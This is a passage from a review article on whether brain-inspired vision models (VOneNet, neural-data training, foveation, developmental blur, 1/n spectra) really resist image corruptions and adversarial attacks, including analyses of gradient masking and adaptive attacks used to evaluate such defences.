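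Researchers may also be able to skip the recordings and impose one of their statistical properties on a network directly. Pirlot and colleagues describe work by Nassar and others (2020) that imposed a pattern found in mouse visual cortex, where the variance of the $n$-th largest component of the neurons' activity is proportional to $1/n$. Networks with this property resisted attacks better, though only on images of handwritten digits.

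### Which part of the brain to copy

Most of the animal studies used V1 rather than the later areas of the ventral stream. Shao and colleagues (2024) compared seven areas of human visual cortex. Training on V1 or V2 improved robustness about equally, V4 helped more, and three later areas helped more still. TO, a region on the side of the brain toward the temporal lobe, helped most. The researchers take this as evidence that the brain builds up robustness step by step, and they saw a similar order in three other people.

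Differences in data quality could also explain this order, at least in part. TO had the cleanest signal of the seven areas, and the fitted model predicted it most accurately. TO ranking first is also surprising, because it responds strongly to motion and researchers don't often study it for object recognition. Shao and colleagues acknowledge both points. Adding noise to the TO data until the model predicted it no better than V1 could separate the effect of the area from that of signal quality.

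By contrast, Federer and colleagues found that training the deeper layers of CORnet-Z on electrode recordings from macaque V4 and IT lowered clean accuracy. They suggest that they may not have found the right settings, or that the recorded neurons were not useful for the categories in CIFAR-100. They measured accuracy rather than resistance to attacks, so the two results could both be correct. Guo and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Dapello and others that used macaque IT data and reported better robustness to white-box attacks and more humanlike errors.

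EEG can't isolate single areas, but it shows when activity occurs. Across the 24 designs that Guo and colleagues tried, robustness correlated most strongly with how well a network predicted the signal between 90 and 140 milliseconds after the image appeared (correlations of 0.53 to 0.61). The relationship was stronger for electrodes slightly forward of the back of the head than for those directly over the early visual areas, even though the networks predicted the signals over the early areas better. Like the fMRI result, this favours later stages. However, the researchers chose the length of the time window because it gave the highest correlation, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

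### Do neural targets work by changing spatial frequency?

Neural data might help simply by teaching a network to ignore fine detail. If so, changing the training images could give the same benefit without any recordings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this on the fMRI-trained networks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. To find out which spatial frequencies a network depends on, they attacked it and measured how the successful perturbations were spread across coarse and fine patterns.

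The more robust networks relied more on very coarse patterns, with fewer than 3.5 cycles across the image. They also relied more on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier work had found to be critical for human object recognition. Robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the middle band and 0.87 with reliance on the coarse patterns.

The researchers then tried to produce these preferences directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band intact and scrambled the positions of the stripes at all other frequencies, so that only the intact band still showed the object. Each network learned to rely more on its intended band, but networks steered toward the middle band or toward both bands became easier to fool. The near-perfect correlation therefore does not show that relying on the middle band causes robustness.

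Steering networks toward coarse patterns made them slightly more robust. In a comparison that matched the training of the fMRI networks, the best of the steered networks was about as robust as the fMRI network trained on LO, one of the later visual areas. Its reliance on coarse patterns had shifted up to four times as far as in the fMRI-trained networks, while the LO-trained network had hardly shifted. A preference for coarse patterns can therefore improve robustness as much as some neural targets do, but it can't be the main reason those targets work. The networks trained on scrambled images were about as similar to the human brain as ordinary networks, apart from a modest increase in similarity to V1 and V4 in one case.

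## Do the adversarial gains hold up under stronger attacks?

VOneNet's adversarial gain has held up under stronger attacks than the original ones, but only for perturbations of about one or two brightness steps out of 255. At four steps, the usual budget for ImageNet, the gain almost disappears. Two other biologically inspired defences fared worse, with better attacks cutting accuracy from 97% to 2% for one and from 62% to 11% for the other. Most foveated and retinal models have had weaker tests than VOneNet.

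### How a network can mislead a gradient attack

In a network with neural noise, each gradient that PGD uses reflects a single random draw. The usual remedy, averaging over $k$ draws of the noise $\xi$, is called expectation over transformation:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y;\, \xi_i)$$

Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times the size of the true gradient. PGD in the ∞-norm uses only the gradient's sign, and a single noisy sample has the correct sign 63% of the time, not much better than guessing. The average of 10 samples has the correct sign 85% of the time, and the average of 100 almost always does.

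Random fixations cause the same problem on a larger scale, because each draw shifts or re-crops the whole image. Averaging helps here too, except with models such as FoveaTer, where no useful gradient passes through the choice of fixations.

A fixed nonlinearity can produce misleading gradients without any randomness. If its response curve is flat or has a step in it, the gradient is zero or useless. The attacker can then use the real stage in the forward pass but substitute a smoother one when computing gradients. Attacks adapted in these ways are very effective against many defences that transform the image. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes its own defence, tested JPEG compression and a set of random transformations at 4/255, and accuracy with each fell below 10% on two networks.

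The gap-junction filter of Yue and colleagues failed once they rewrote it as a 600-layer network that gradients could pass through. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient, and suggest that real vision may benefit from this masking because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient whether or not the retina receives feedback.

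Gradient masking leaves adversarial perturbations in place, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for adaptive attacks designed against the specific defence. It applies the same standard to security work and to scientific work on the gap between people and machines, which matters here because many biologically inspired models have a scientific purpose.

Evaluators also use two simpler checks, adding attacks that only query the model and raising $\varepsilon$ until accuracy collapses. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lets the attacker turn any image uniform grey, so if a network still does better than chance, the attack is broken. An attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a large $\varepsilon$ can still miss perturbations at a small one.

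### The saturated networks of 2017

Real neurons collect their inputs on branching dendrites, parts of which behave like switches. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) based a defence on this behaviour in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. An adversarial perturbation can work by adding up tiny changes in many pixels, and a switch that is firmly on or off does not respond to tiny changes. Nayebi and Ganguli therefore trained networks with a penalty that pushed units into the flat parts of their response curves, a state called saturation.

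Three networks were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a one-step gradient attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The saturated networks scored between 94% and 98%, compared with 0% to 6% for ordinary networks and 82% to 91% for adversarially trained ones. The saturated networks were also reported to be unusually robust to iterative attacks.

The next month, in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and found the same apparent robustness. One sigmoid network scored 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under the one-step attack. But for 97.9% of the images, the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack left them unchanged.

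The cause was rounding. A sigmoid unit's output is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its slope is $\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$. For an input of 40, the output is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, which makes the computed slope 0. Dividing the input by 10 still gives an output of 0.98, but the slope is now 0.018, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the inputs in this way only while computing the gradient. When they applied the resulting perturbations to the original saturated network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%, slightly below the 2.5% of an ordinary network. A similar change cut another saturated network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

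Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that their attack would break the original networks. It probably would, because they had reproduced both the symptom and a similar pattern of weights. Croce and Hein describe the same fault in a later CIFAR-10 model, whose gradients vanished because its output scores were very large. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to measure the model's robustness much more accurately.

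### VOneNet's own controls

Dapello and colleagues knew this history and took more care than most. Their attacks ran through the whole network, including the VOneBlock. To keep the gradient intact, they drew the noise $\xi$ separately and treated it as a constant, a method called reparameterization. For a channel with activation $\mu$ and output $r = \mu + \sqrt{\mu}\,\xi$, the derivative is

$$\frac{dr}{d\mu} = 1 + \frac{\xi}{2\sqrt{\mu}}$$

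This averages 1, the value it would have without noise, so the gradient is right on average. A single draw can be far off, because the standard deviation is 0.88 at the mean response of 0.324 and 5 at $\mu = 0.01$. Weak channels therefore add a lot of noise to the gradient.

This is why the attack averaged ten gradients at every step. At an ∞-norm budget of 1/255, averaging lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy from 36.4% with single gradients to 30.3%. Dapello and colleagues then tuned the attack on 500 images at the same budget. With the best step size and 128 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for the plain ResNet50. Running 1,000 steps instead of 64 lowered accuracy by only another half point, and random restarts didn't strengthen the attack. Accuracy also fell steadily as the budget grew and eventually reached zero, as it should if the attack works.

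The most informative control was to switch the noise off after training, during both the attack and the classification. At least half of the gain remained, and random gradients can't account for that part because the attacker had exact gradients.

Even exact gradients can be misleading, as they were for the saturated networks. Dapello and colleagues therefore attacked the noise-free version with a second method, which starts from a successful perturbation and moves along the boundary between two labels toward the original image. Accuracy was nearly the same as under PGD at both perturbation budgets used in the main tests. This is good evidence against gradient masking close to the original image, but the second attack also uses gradients, and Dapello and colleagues did not add a gradient-free one.

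Shah and Raj later tested the V1 front end independently with Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. They drew the VOneBlock's noise once and used it for every test image, so the attacker faced a fixed network. The V1 front end had a large advantage over the plain network, averaged over attack budgets up to about 2/255, and because the noise was fixed, this advantage doesn't come from random gradients.

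### Why VOneNet has no AutoAttack score

Hoak and colleagues wanted to run the full AutoAttack on every suitable model in the Brain-Score library. From the 240 available, they removed 89 that did not fit ImageNet's categories or that they could not evaluate because of gradient masking, and then all seven VOne models, leaving 144. They write that AutoAttack could not run on the VOne models because of altered or masked gradients, and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these models' robustness.

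The study didn't measure accuracy under attack for any VOne model, so it can't show that these models are less robust than Dapello and colleagues reported. Masking alone doesn't usually stop an attack from running. The attack on the saturated networks, for example, ran normally but gave an accuracy that was far too high.

Noise may be a better explanation. AutoAttack includes FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and in a noisy network that change differs on every run. Dapello and colleagues had avoided such attacks because they were hard to tune for noisy networks. After freezing the noise, Shah and Raj ran Auto-PGD on a VOneBlock network with the same software library that Hoak and colleagues used. Freezing the noise might let AutoAttack's other three attacks run as well.

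The controls make it unlikely that gradient masking explains most of VOneNet's gain at a perturbation size of 1/255, though the suspicion is still reasonable in principle. A much more serious limitation is that the perturbations are so small.

### How small the perturbations were

VOneNet's main tests used ∞-norm budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, which is 16 times the first and four times the second. The last row of this table comes from the retrained model of Piper and colleagues (2025), and the others come from the original one:

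| ∞-norm budget | Largest change to a pixel value, in brightness steps | VOneResNet50 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0 | 71.7% |
| 1/1020 | 0.25 | 61.9% |
| 1/255 | 1 | 30.3% (26.0% under the tuned attack) |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.2% |

An attack of size 1/1020 changes each pixel value by at most a quarter of a step, but an ordinary image file stores only whole steps. Saving the attacked image rounds every value back to the original, so the attack is possible only for someone who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network.

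Dapello and colleagues chose these budgets to reveal differences between ordinary networks, which all fail at larger budgets. The choice is suitable for comparing models that were not trained to resist attacks, but results at these budgets give little evidence of whether a model would be useful as a defence. VOneNet fails as a defence at 4/255, and AutoAttack is not needed to show this because plain PGD already brings its accuracy close to zero.

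### A defence that did well under AutoAttack

A good AutoAttack score would not have proved VOneNet robust either. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) bases its defence on the eye's constant small movements and on the way an object looks sharper or blurrier depending on where the eye fixates. The network receives four versions of each CIFAR image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each version gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour.

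Classifiers attached to several layers of the network then vote, because a perturbation that fools the last layer often fails to fool earlier ones. The voting rule, CrossMax, works as follows:

1. Subtract from each classifier's scores its own highest score, so that no classifier can dominate by being overconfident.
2. Subtract from each category's scores the highest score that any classifier gives it.
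3. For each category, keep only the $k$-th highest of the remaining scores. The released code uses the third highest.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their models, without any adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable to the top three models on the leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points better than the best model.

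Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and found clear signs of gradient masking. The loss surface around an image was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared once they fixed the random choices. To test the original attack, they retrained the network's final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby, but the attack found one in only 60% of cases.

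They then built a stronger attack one step at a time. The table shows the defence's accuracy at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

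Removing CrossMax from the attacker's copy of the model made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. CrossMax counts only one classifier's score for each category, and which classifier that is changes as the attack progresses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to hinder attackers. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, which is easy to attack, and transferred the resulting perturbations to the real defence. They used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but the drop in accuracy is far larger than that.

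The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Perturbations could therefore grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues fixed the error and now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

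Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with properly bounded attacks. That was for a larger version of the defence, with classifiers on all 54 layers, so it doesn't contradict the 13.8%. Both figures are well below the original 48%.

Fort also objects that some of the successful attacks changed what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of answers, mostly labeled an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as the network had. If this happened often, robust accuracy at 8/255 would count some reasonable answers as errors. Two pictures are too few to show whether it does, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like anything meaningful.

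### How the other models were tested

The next table covers models from the earlier sections whose attack budgets are known. Budgets are in brightness steps out of 255, so the ImageNet leaderboard's budget of 4/255 is written as 4.

| Model | Attack | ∞-norm budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 front end, Dapello and colleagues | PGD with averaged gradients | 0.25 and 1 |
| Retina and V1, Piper and colleagues (2025) | PGD in twelve settings | several, including 4 |
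| Gap-junction filter, Yue and colleagues | PGD that skipped the filter; an adaptive attack then succeeded | 8 |
| R-Blur, Shah and Raj | Auto-PGD, with noise and fixations frozen | 0.5 to 2 |
| Fisheye sampling, Reddy and colleagues | Mostly five-step PGD | up to 13 |
| Fisheye sampling, retested by Shah and Raj | Auto-PGD, with fixations frozen | 0.5 to 2 |
| Texture stage, Gant and colleagues | Five-step PGD | 1.3 |
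| FALcon and GFNet, Mukherjee and colleagues | Perturbations transferred from another network | 8 |
| Mouse V1 data, Li and colleagues | PGD and several others | about 0.9 for the smallest successful change |
| Human EEG data, Guo and colleagues | PGD and Carlini–Wagner | mostly up to 0.26 |

Most of the large perturbation budgets in the table were tested only with weak attacks. The texture stage kept 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), but the attack used five steps of PGD, which is few for a stage that makes random choices.

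R-Blur is the most carefully tested of the foveated models. Shah and Raj varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 100 and found that the results at 25 and 50 steps were within 0.1 points of each other, after which more steps made no difference. Letting the gradient bypass R-Blur weakened the attack, so the gradients that pass through it contain useful information. Averaging ten gradients changed nothing, but this check is harder to interpret because all ten would have been identical if the noise was still frozen.

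Neural-data regularization raises fewer concerns about gradient masking because the trained network is usually an ordinary one, with no noise or fixed stage to obscure the gradients. Shao and colleagues' (2024) fMRI-trained networks also kept their advantage under the full AutoAttack. But the mouse and EEG results, like VOneNet's main ones, don't show that the networks would withstand an attack at 4/255.

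## Which properties of the biological models produce the gains?

Biological front ends and neural targets change several things about a network at once, so their gains may not depend on a detailed resemblance to the brain. The gains could come from reliance on coarse image content, responses that change smoothly as the image changes, or noise during training, none of which requires simulated neurons or recordings from an animal. Noise is the best-supported explanation for the V1 front end's resistance to small attacks. Reliance on coarse content explains much of how the gains vary across types of image corruption. The evidence on smoothness is weaker, and the only experiments that imposed a brain-like spectrum used handwritten digits.

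### Coarse content helps with noise and hurts with fog

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad gradients to stripes one pixel wide. In photographs, a pattern's power falls roughly with the square of its spatial frequency $f$. Gaussian pixel noise has the same power $\sigma^2$ at every frequency, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(f) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma^2 f^2}$$

Doubling the frequency cuts the ratio to a quarter. A network that uses only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction discards three quarters of the noise but little of the image.

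Ordinary networks use fine patterns because these patterns help predict the label. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet classifiers on pictures with only the finest detail, which people can hardly see. These classifiers still reached 50% accuracy. When the opposite filter left only simple blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

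Reduced contrast affects different frequencies than noise does. If a program shrinks every pixel's distance from the image's mean brightness $m$ by a factor $c$, the change to the image is

$$x' - x = -(1-c)(x - m)$$

Lowering an image's contrast subtracts a scaled copy of the image, so most of the change is in coarse patterns. Fog is a smooth haze and also changes mainly the coarse content. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail therefore has less reliable information to use. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%. Training on images with Gaussian noise also makes networks less accurate on fog and contrast corruptions.

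Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding one striped pattern at a time to the images. Networks trained with noise or adversarial perturbations tolerated fine stripes far better than an ordinary network did, but they handled the coarsest stripes slightly worse. When a plain low-pass filter, which removes fine patterns, was put in front of an ordinary network, accuracy improved on noise and blur but fell on fog and contrast. On Tiny ImageNet, the VOneBlock with neural noise also helps with pixel noise and hurts with fog and contrast, so that pattern is not evidence of anything specific to V1.

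Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the network had become more tolerant of coarse stripes. The arrangement of the coarse patterns evidently matters as well as their strength.

### Do neural targets teach the same preference?

For the mouse recordings, the answer seems to be largely yes. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, re-examined the experiment in which Li and colleagues trained networks to match similarities from a model of mouse V1. Those similarities turn out to track the similarity of the images' raw pixels closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Attias and colleagues therefore replaced the neural target with

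$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_{ij} > 0.8 \\ -1 & \text{if } p_{ij} < -0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the pixels of images $i$ and $j$, after subtracting each image's mean.

Against Gaussian noise and an attack that uses only the network's answers, networks trained on this target did about as well as those trained on mouse data. Neither target helped against SimBA, another attack that only queries the network. Attias and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, so the two targets might not perform similarly against those.

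The new target favours coarse content because coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) hold most of an image's power and so dominate pixel similarity. Two images that differ only in fine detail have a similarity near 1, so the target trains the network to respond to them almost identically. As one would expect, the networks improved most on corruptions that alter fine detail. Attias and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and others that found a similar reliance on low frequencies in networks trained on neural data.

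This is a good control for the mouse experiment because it uses the same loss without any neurons. The thresholds were important because raw pixel similarities gave no protection against perturbations transferred from another network. The mouse data therefore contained something useful beyond raw pixel similarities, although a simple rule can replace it.

Coarse content explains less of the gains from human fMRI. Steering networks toward coarse patterns shifted their preferences much further than fMRI training did, but made them only modestly more robust. Shao and colleagues (2026) also tried the more common method of filtering some of the training images, which did not improve robustness to attack. Coarse content still matters somewhat, since scrambling only the coarsest patterns during training made networks easier to fool, and did so more than scrambling the middle band.

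Among the fMRI-trained networks and their controls, the more robust ones relied less on the finest patterns (a rank correlation of −0.81), but they also relied less on fairly coarse patterns with 7 to 14 cycles across the image (−0.67). Relying on coarser patterns therefore does not always go with greater robustness.

To show that a V1 front end adds something specifically biological, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary filter that passes the same frequencies in the same proportions, with the same noise in both networks. Yin and colleagues did not match their filter to V1 in this way. Shao and colleagues point out that a fixed low-pass layer changes the gradients that a white-box attack uses, so such filters also need careful testing.

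### Training from blurred to sharp

A network can also acquire a preference for coarse content through its training schedule. Newborn babies have very blurred vision, which sharpens over the first years of life. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, imitated this with an ordinary convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, training ran for 200 passes through the data:

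1. For the first 13 passes, they blurred every image with a Gaussian of standard deviation 2 pixels.
2. For the next 27 passes, the standard deviation was 1 pixel for most images.
3. For the last 160 passes, most images were sharp.

In the second and third stages, some images kept the earlier levels of blur so that the network would not forget what it had learned. The program set each image's blur level at random, with probability proportional to the number of passes assigned to that level, so 20% of the images in the last stage were blurred.

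The results for ResNet-18 below convert the paper's error rates to accuracies:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp images only | 94.6% | 75.4% |
| Blurred to sharp | 93.4% | 82.4% |
| Blurred to sharp, without the later blurred images | 79.8% | 76.5% |
| Sharp to blurred | 85.1% | 64.0% |
| 20% blurred images throughout | 93.8% | 82.0% |

The schedule improves accuracy on corrupted images by 7.0 points with no biological front end and almost no extra training time. But blurring a fifth of the images throughout training gives 6.6 of those points and slightly better accuracy on clean images, so most of the benefit comes from ordinary data augmentation. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.4 points to starting with poor vision. That difference is too small to support the claim, since the paper reports two results for blurred-to-sharp training of a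 ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that differ by 1.2 points.

The gain is smaller on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 46.3% to 50.8% with ResNet-18 and from 48.1% to 51.0% with ResNet-50, while accuracy on clean images fell by 2.1 and 5.0 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the schedule improved robustness to noise, snow, frost and several kinds of blur but reduced robustness to changes in brightness and contrast. The loss on contrast fits the explanation based on coarse content. The improvement on blur is less surprising because the network had trained on a similar distortion.

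Blurring helped much less against adversarial attacks. At a budget of 2/255, the schedule lowered PGD's success rate from 54.3% to 50.4%, and it gave no improvement when combined with adversarial training.

Blur may also be less useful to copy from infant vision than reduced contrast sensitivity. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat et al., 2025) simulated the development of sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25. To simulate contrast sensitivity, it split each training image into frequency components and deleted those weaker than a threshold that fell with simulated age. Contrast development alone improved robustness to most corruptions and attacks. Blur alone helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but did little against noise or weather.

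Deleting weak components also favours coarse content, since most weak components in a photograph are fine. But it keeps strong fine patterns that blurring would remove. That difference might explain the better results, though testing this would require a comparison with blur that removes the same amount of power.

With all three kinds of development, accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested rose from 11% to 39%. As a control, Lu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the simulated ages. The correct order produced a stronger preference for shape over texture than the shuffled one. They report this control only for shape preference, so it doesn't show that the order matters for robustness.

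### A code whose variance falls as 1/n

The gains might also come from how the variance in a neural population's activity is spread across different patterns of joint activity. Suppose researchers record many neurons while an animal views many images. Principal component analysis finds the pattern of joint activity that varies most across the images, then the pattern that varies most among those uncorrelated with it, and so on. The variances of these patterns, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, form the eigenspectrum.

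Stringer and others measured it in about 10,000 neurons of mouse V1 and found that

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

The tenth component therefore has about a tenth of the variance of the first. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, summarize the theory that Stringer and others proposed to explain this value. Its main result can be reached by a rough argument:

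1. Suppose that images vary in $d$ independent ways, and that each component's response rises and falls in waves as the image changes. Later components have more waves and so encode finer distinctions.
2. The number of components with up to $k$ waves in each direction grows as $k^d$, so component $n$ has about $k = n^{1/d}$ waves.
3. A response with more waves has steeper slopes. Its average squared slope is proportional to $k^2\lambda_n$, or $n^{2/d}\,n^{-\alpha}$.
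4. The population's total sensitivity to small changes is the sum of these terms:

$$\sum_n n^{\,2/d-\alpha}$$

As the number of neurons grows, this sum stays finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. Photographs vary in many ways, so $d$ is large and the threshold is only slightly above 1. If the variance falls more slowly than this, the fine components add up without limit, and a tiny change in the image can cause a huge change in the response. If it falls much faster, the code is smooth but captures little detail. Stringer and others suggested that V1 balances smoothness against detail.

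A real network has finitely many units, so its sensitivity never becomes infinite, but the exponent still affects how much variance the later components hold. Of 1,000 components, the last 900 hold about 31% of the variance if $\alpha = 1$ and 70% if $\alpha = 0.5$.

### Training networks toward 1/n

Nassar and colleagues imposed this spectrum on small networks that classify handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the training loss for every component from the tenth onward:

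$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \ge 10}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\; \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)\right]$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the target, which falls as $1/n$; $N$ is the number of units in the layer; and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term penalizes any departure from the target, and the other term adds to the penalty when a component has too much variance.

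The penalty made a network with one hidden layer much more robust to one-step attacks and to 40-step PGD. In networks with three hidden layers, it helped when applied to all three layers. Applying it to the last layer alone helped a convolutional network but not a fully connected one.

In another test, Nassar and colleagues flattened the spectrum of the middle layer, so that every component had the same variance. This made the networks easier to fool, as the theory predicts. In the fully connected network, restoring a $1/n$ spectrum in the last layer did not undo this effect, so a brain-like spectrum at the output isn't enough for robustness.

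The single-layer result is harder to reconcile with the theory. The ordinary network concentrated its variance in far fewer components than the regularized one, so the penalty improved robustness by spreading the variance out. If the ordinary network had been fragile because its spectrum fell too slowly, the penalty should have improved robustness by concentrating the variance.

Nassar and colleagues also tested a non-biological control that penalizes the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image. This penalty directly reduces sensitivity to small changes in the image, without specifying a spectrum. Networks trained with it resisted attacks better than those trained toward a $1/n$ spectrum, although their own spectra did not follow $1/n$. A smooth response can therefore bring robustness without the spectrum found in V1. The spectral penalty did better in only one comparison, which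 tested convolutional networks on images with random noise.

Nassar and colleagues used an exponent of 1 as the target in every experiment, so there is also no evidence that 1 is the best choice. Training matched networks toward 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would show whether the value found in V1 matters or whether the penalty acts as a general regularizer.

The spectrum of macaque V1 also has an exponent of about 1, but results from larger networks support the theory only weakly. Adversarially trained ResNets have higher exponents than ordinary ones of the same architecture, but still well below 1. Across 40 models, the correlation between exponent and adversarial accuracy is only 0.36, and it depends on how the measured layer is chosen. *Adversarial* robustness can evidently improve a great deal without the spectrum becoming much closer to that of V1.

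A single exponent may also be too simple to describe a spectrum. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) found that the spectra of its networks followed one power law for the early components and another for the later ones, a pattern also reported in mouse V1. Networks trained with the paper's method were more robust than networks with ordinary end-to-end training, and the later part of their spectra fell faster. The two groups differed in their whole training method, so the comparison can't show that the spectrum caused the difference in robustness.

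### How noise hides an attack

The V1 front end loses most of its adversarial gain without neural noise. The geometry of its responses suggests that noise helps by making many responses to an attacked image look just like responses to the clean one. Repeated showings of one image to a noisy layer produce a cloud of responses instead of a single point, and an attack shifts the centre of the cloud. If the shift is small compared with the cloud's width, the clean and attacked clouds overlap heavily.

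Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every channel and that the attack shifts the average response by a distance $\Delta$. The best possible test for telling one attacked response from one clean response then makes errors with probability

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\Delta = \sigma/2$, the test is wrong 40% of the time, close to guessing. For $\Delta = 6\sigma$, it is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The same formula applies to clean photographs of two different objects, so stronger noise also hides differences that the network needs.

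Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, measured these clouds in several networks. For VOneResNet50, they trained a linear classifier to separate the VOneBlock's responses to clean and attacked versions of the same image. The two were harder to separate when the attack was weaker. On CIFAR-10, increasing the noise made the clean and attacked responses overlap more, but it also made different object categories harder to separate, and clean accuracy fell. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate level of noise.

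Adversarial training works differently from VOneNet. The researchers perturbed each of 100 images in 50 ways and tracked the responses through the network's layers. In the adversarially trained network, the spread of responses to each image stayed about the same from layer to layer. In VOneResNet50 the spread grew, as it does in an ordinary network, but under weak attacks it was little larger than the spread that noise alone produced for the clean image. This may be why VOneNet's protection disappears at larger attack budgets, since a large enough shift moves the responses outside the range the noise produces.

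Overlap can't explain the part of VOneNet's gain that remains when the noise is switched off after training. That part must come from what the later layers have learned. Let $g$ be those layers, $r$ their input without noise, $\xi$ a random draw with variance 1 in each channel, and $J$ the matrix of slopes of $g$ with respect to $r$. For small noise, a squared-error loss and a network that already fits its labels well,

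$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(r + \sigma\xi) - y\|^2 \approx \|g(r) - y\|^2 + \sigma^2 \|J\|^2$$

Training with small amounts of noise penalizes steep slopes, much like the gradient penalty that worked well for Nassar and colleagues. The VOneBlock's noise is not small, so this is only a rough guide. Noise also encourages models to rely on coarse content, as Yin and colleagues found when they added it to images, so the three explanations overlap.

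### Does the noise have to be neural?

Dapello and colleagues (2021) replaced the VOneBlock's neuron-like noise, which grows with a channel's activity, with Gaussian noise of one fixed strength. This made the network only marginally easier to fool, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on matching the statistics of real neurons.

Noise also improves robustness outside vision. Dapello and colleagues trained a network to recognize 793 spoken words and added Gaussian noise to the output of a simulated inner ear. The noise made the network almost as robust as an adversarially trained version. Adding noise only during training helped significantly, and keeping it on during the attack helped further. As in vision, too much noise made the network less robust.

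The filters before the noise seem to matter. In the original VOneNet experiments, adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 brought less than half of the improvement that the filters and noise produced together. One possible reason is that a trainable first layer can learn to strengthen its outputs until the noise hardly affects them, which fixed filters can't do. If so, the filters help because they are fixed rather than because they resemble V1. Consistent with this idea, spreading the Gabor filters' parameters evenly instead of following measurements from V1 did not reduce robustness to attacks. A direct test would combine the same noise with fixed filters that are not Gabor filters, such as random ones or plain blurs of several sizes.

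## Do models that predict brain responses better also resist corruptions and attacks better?

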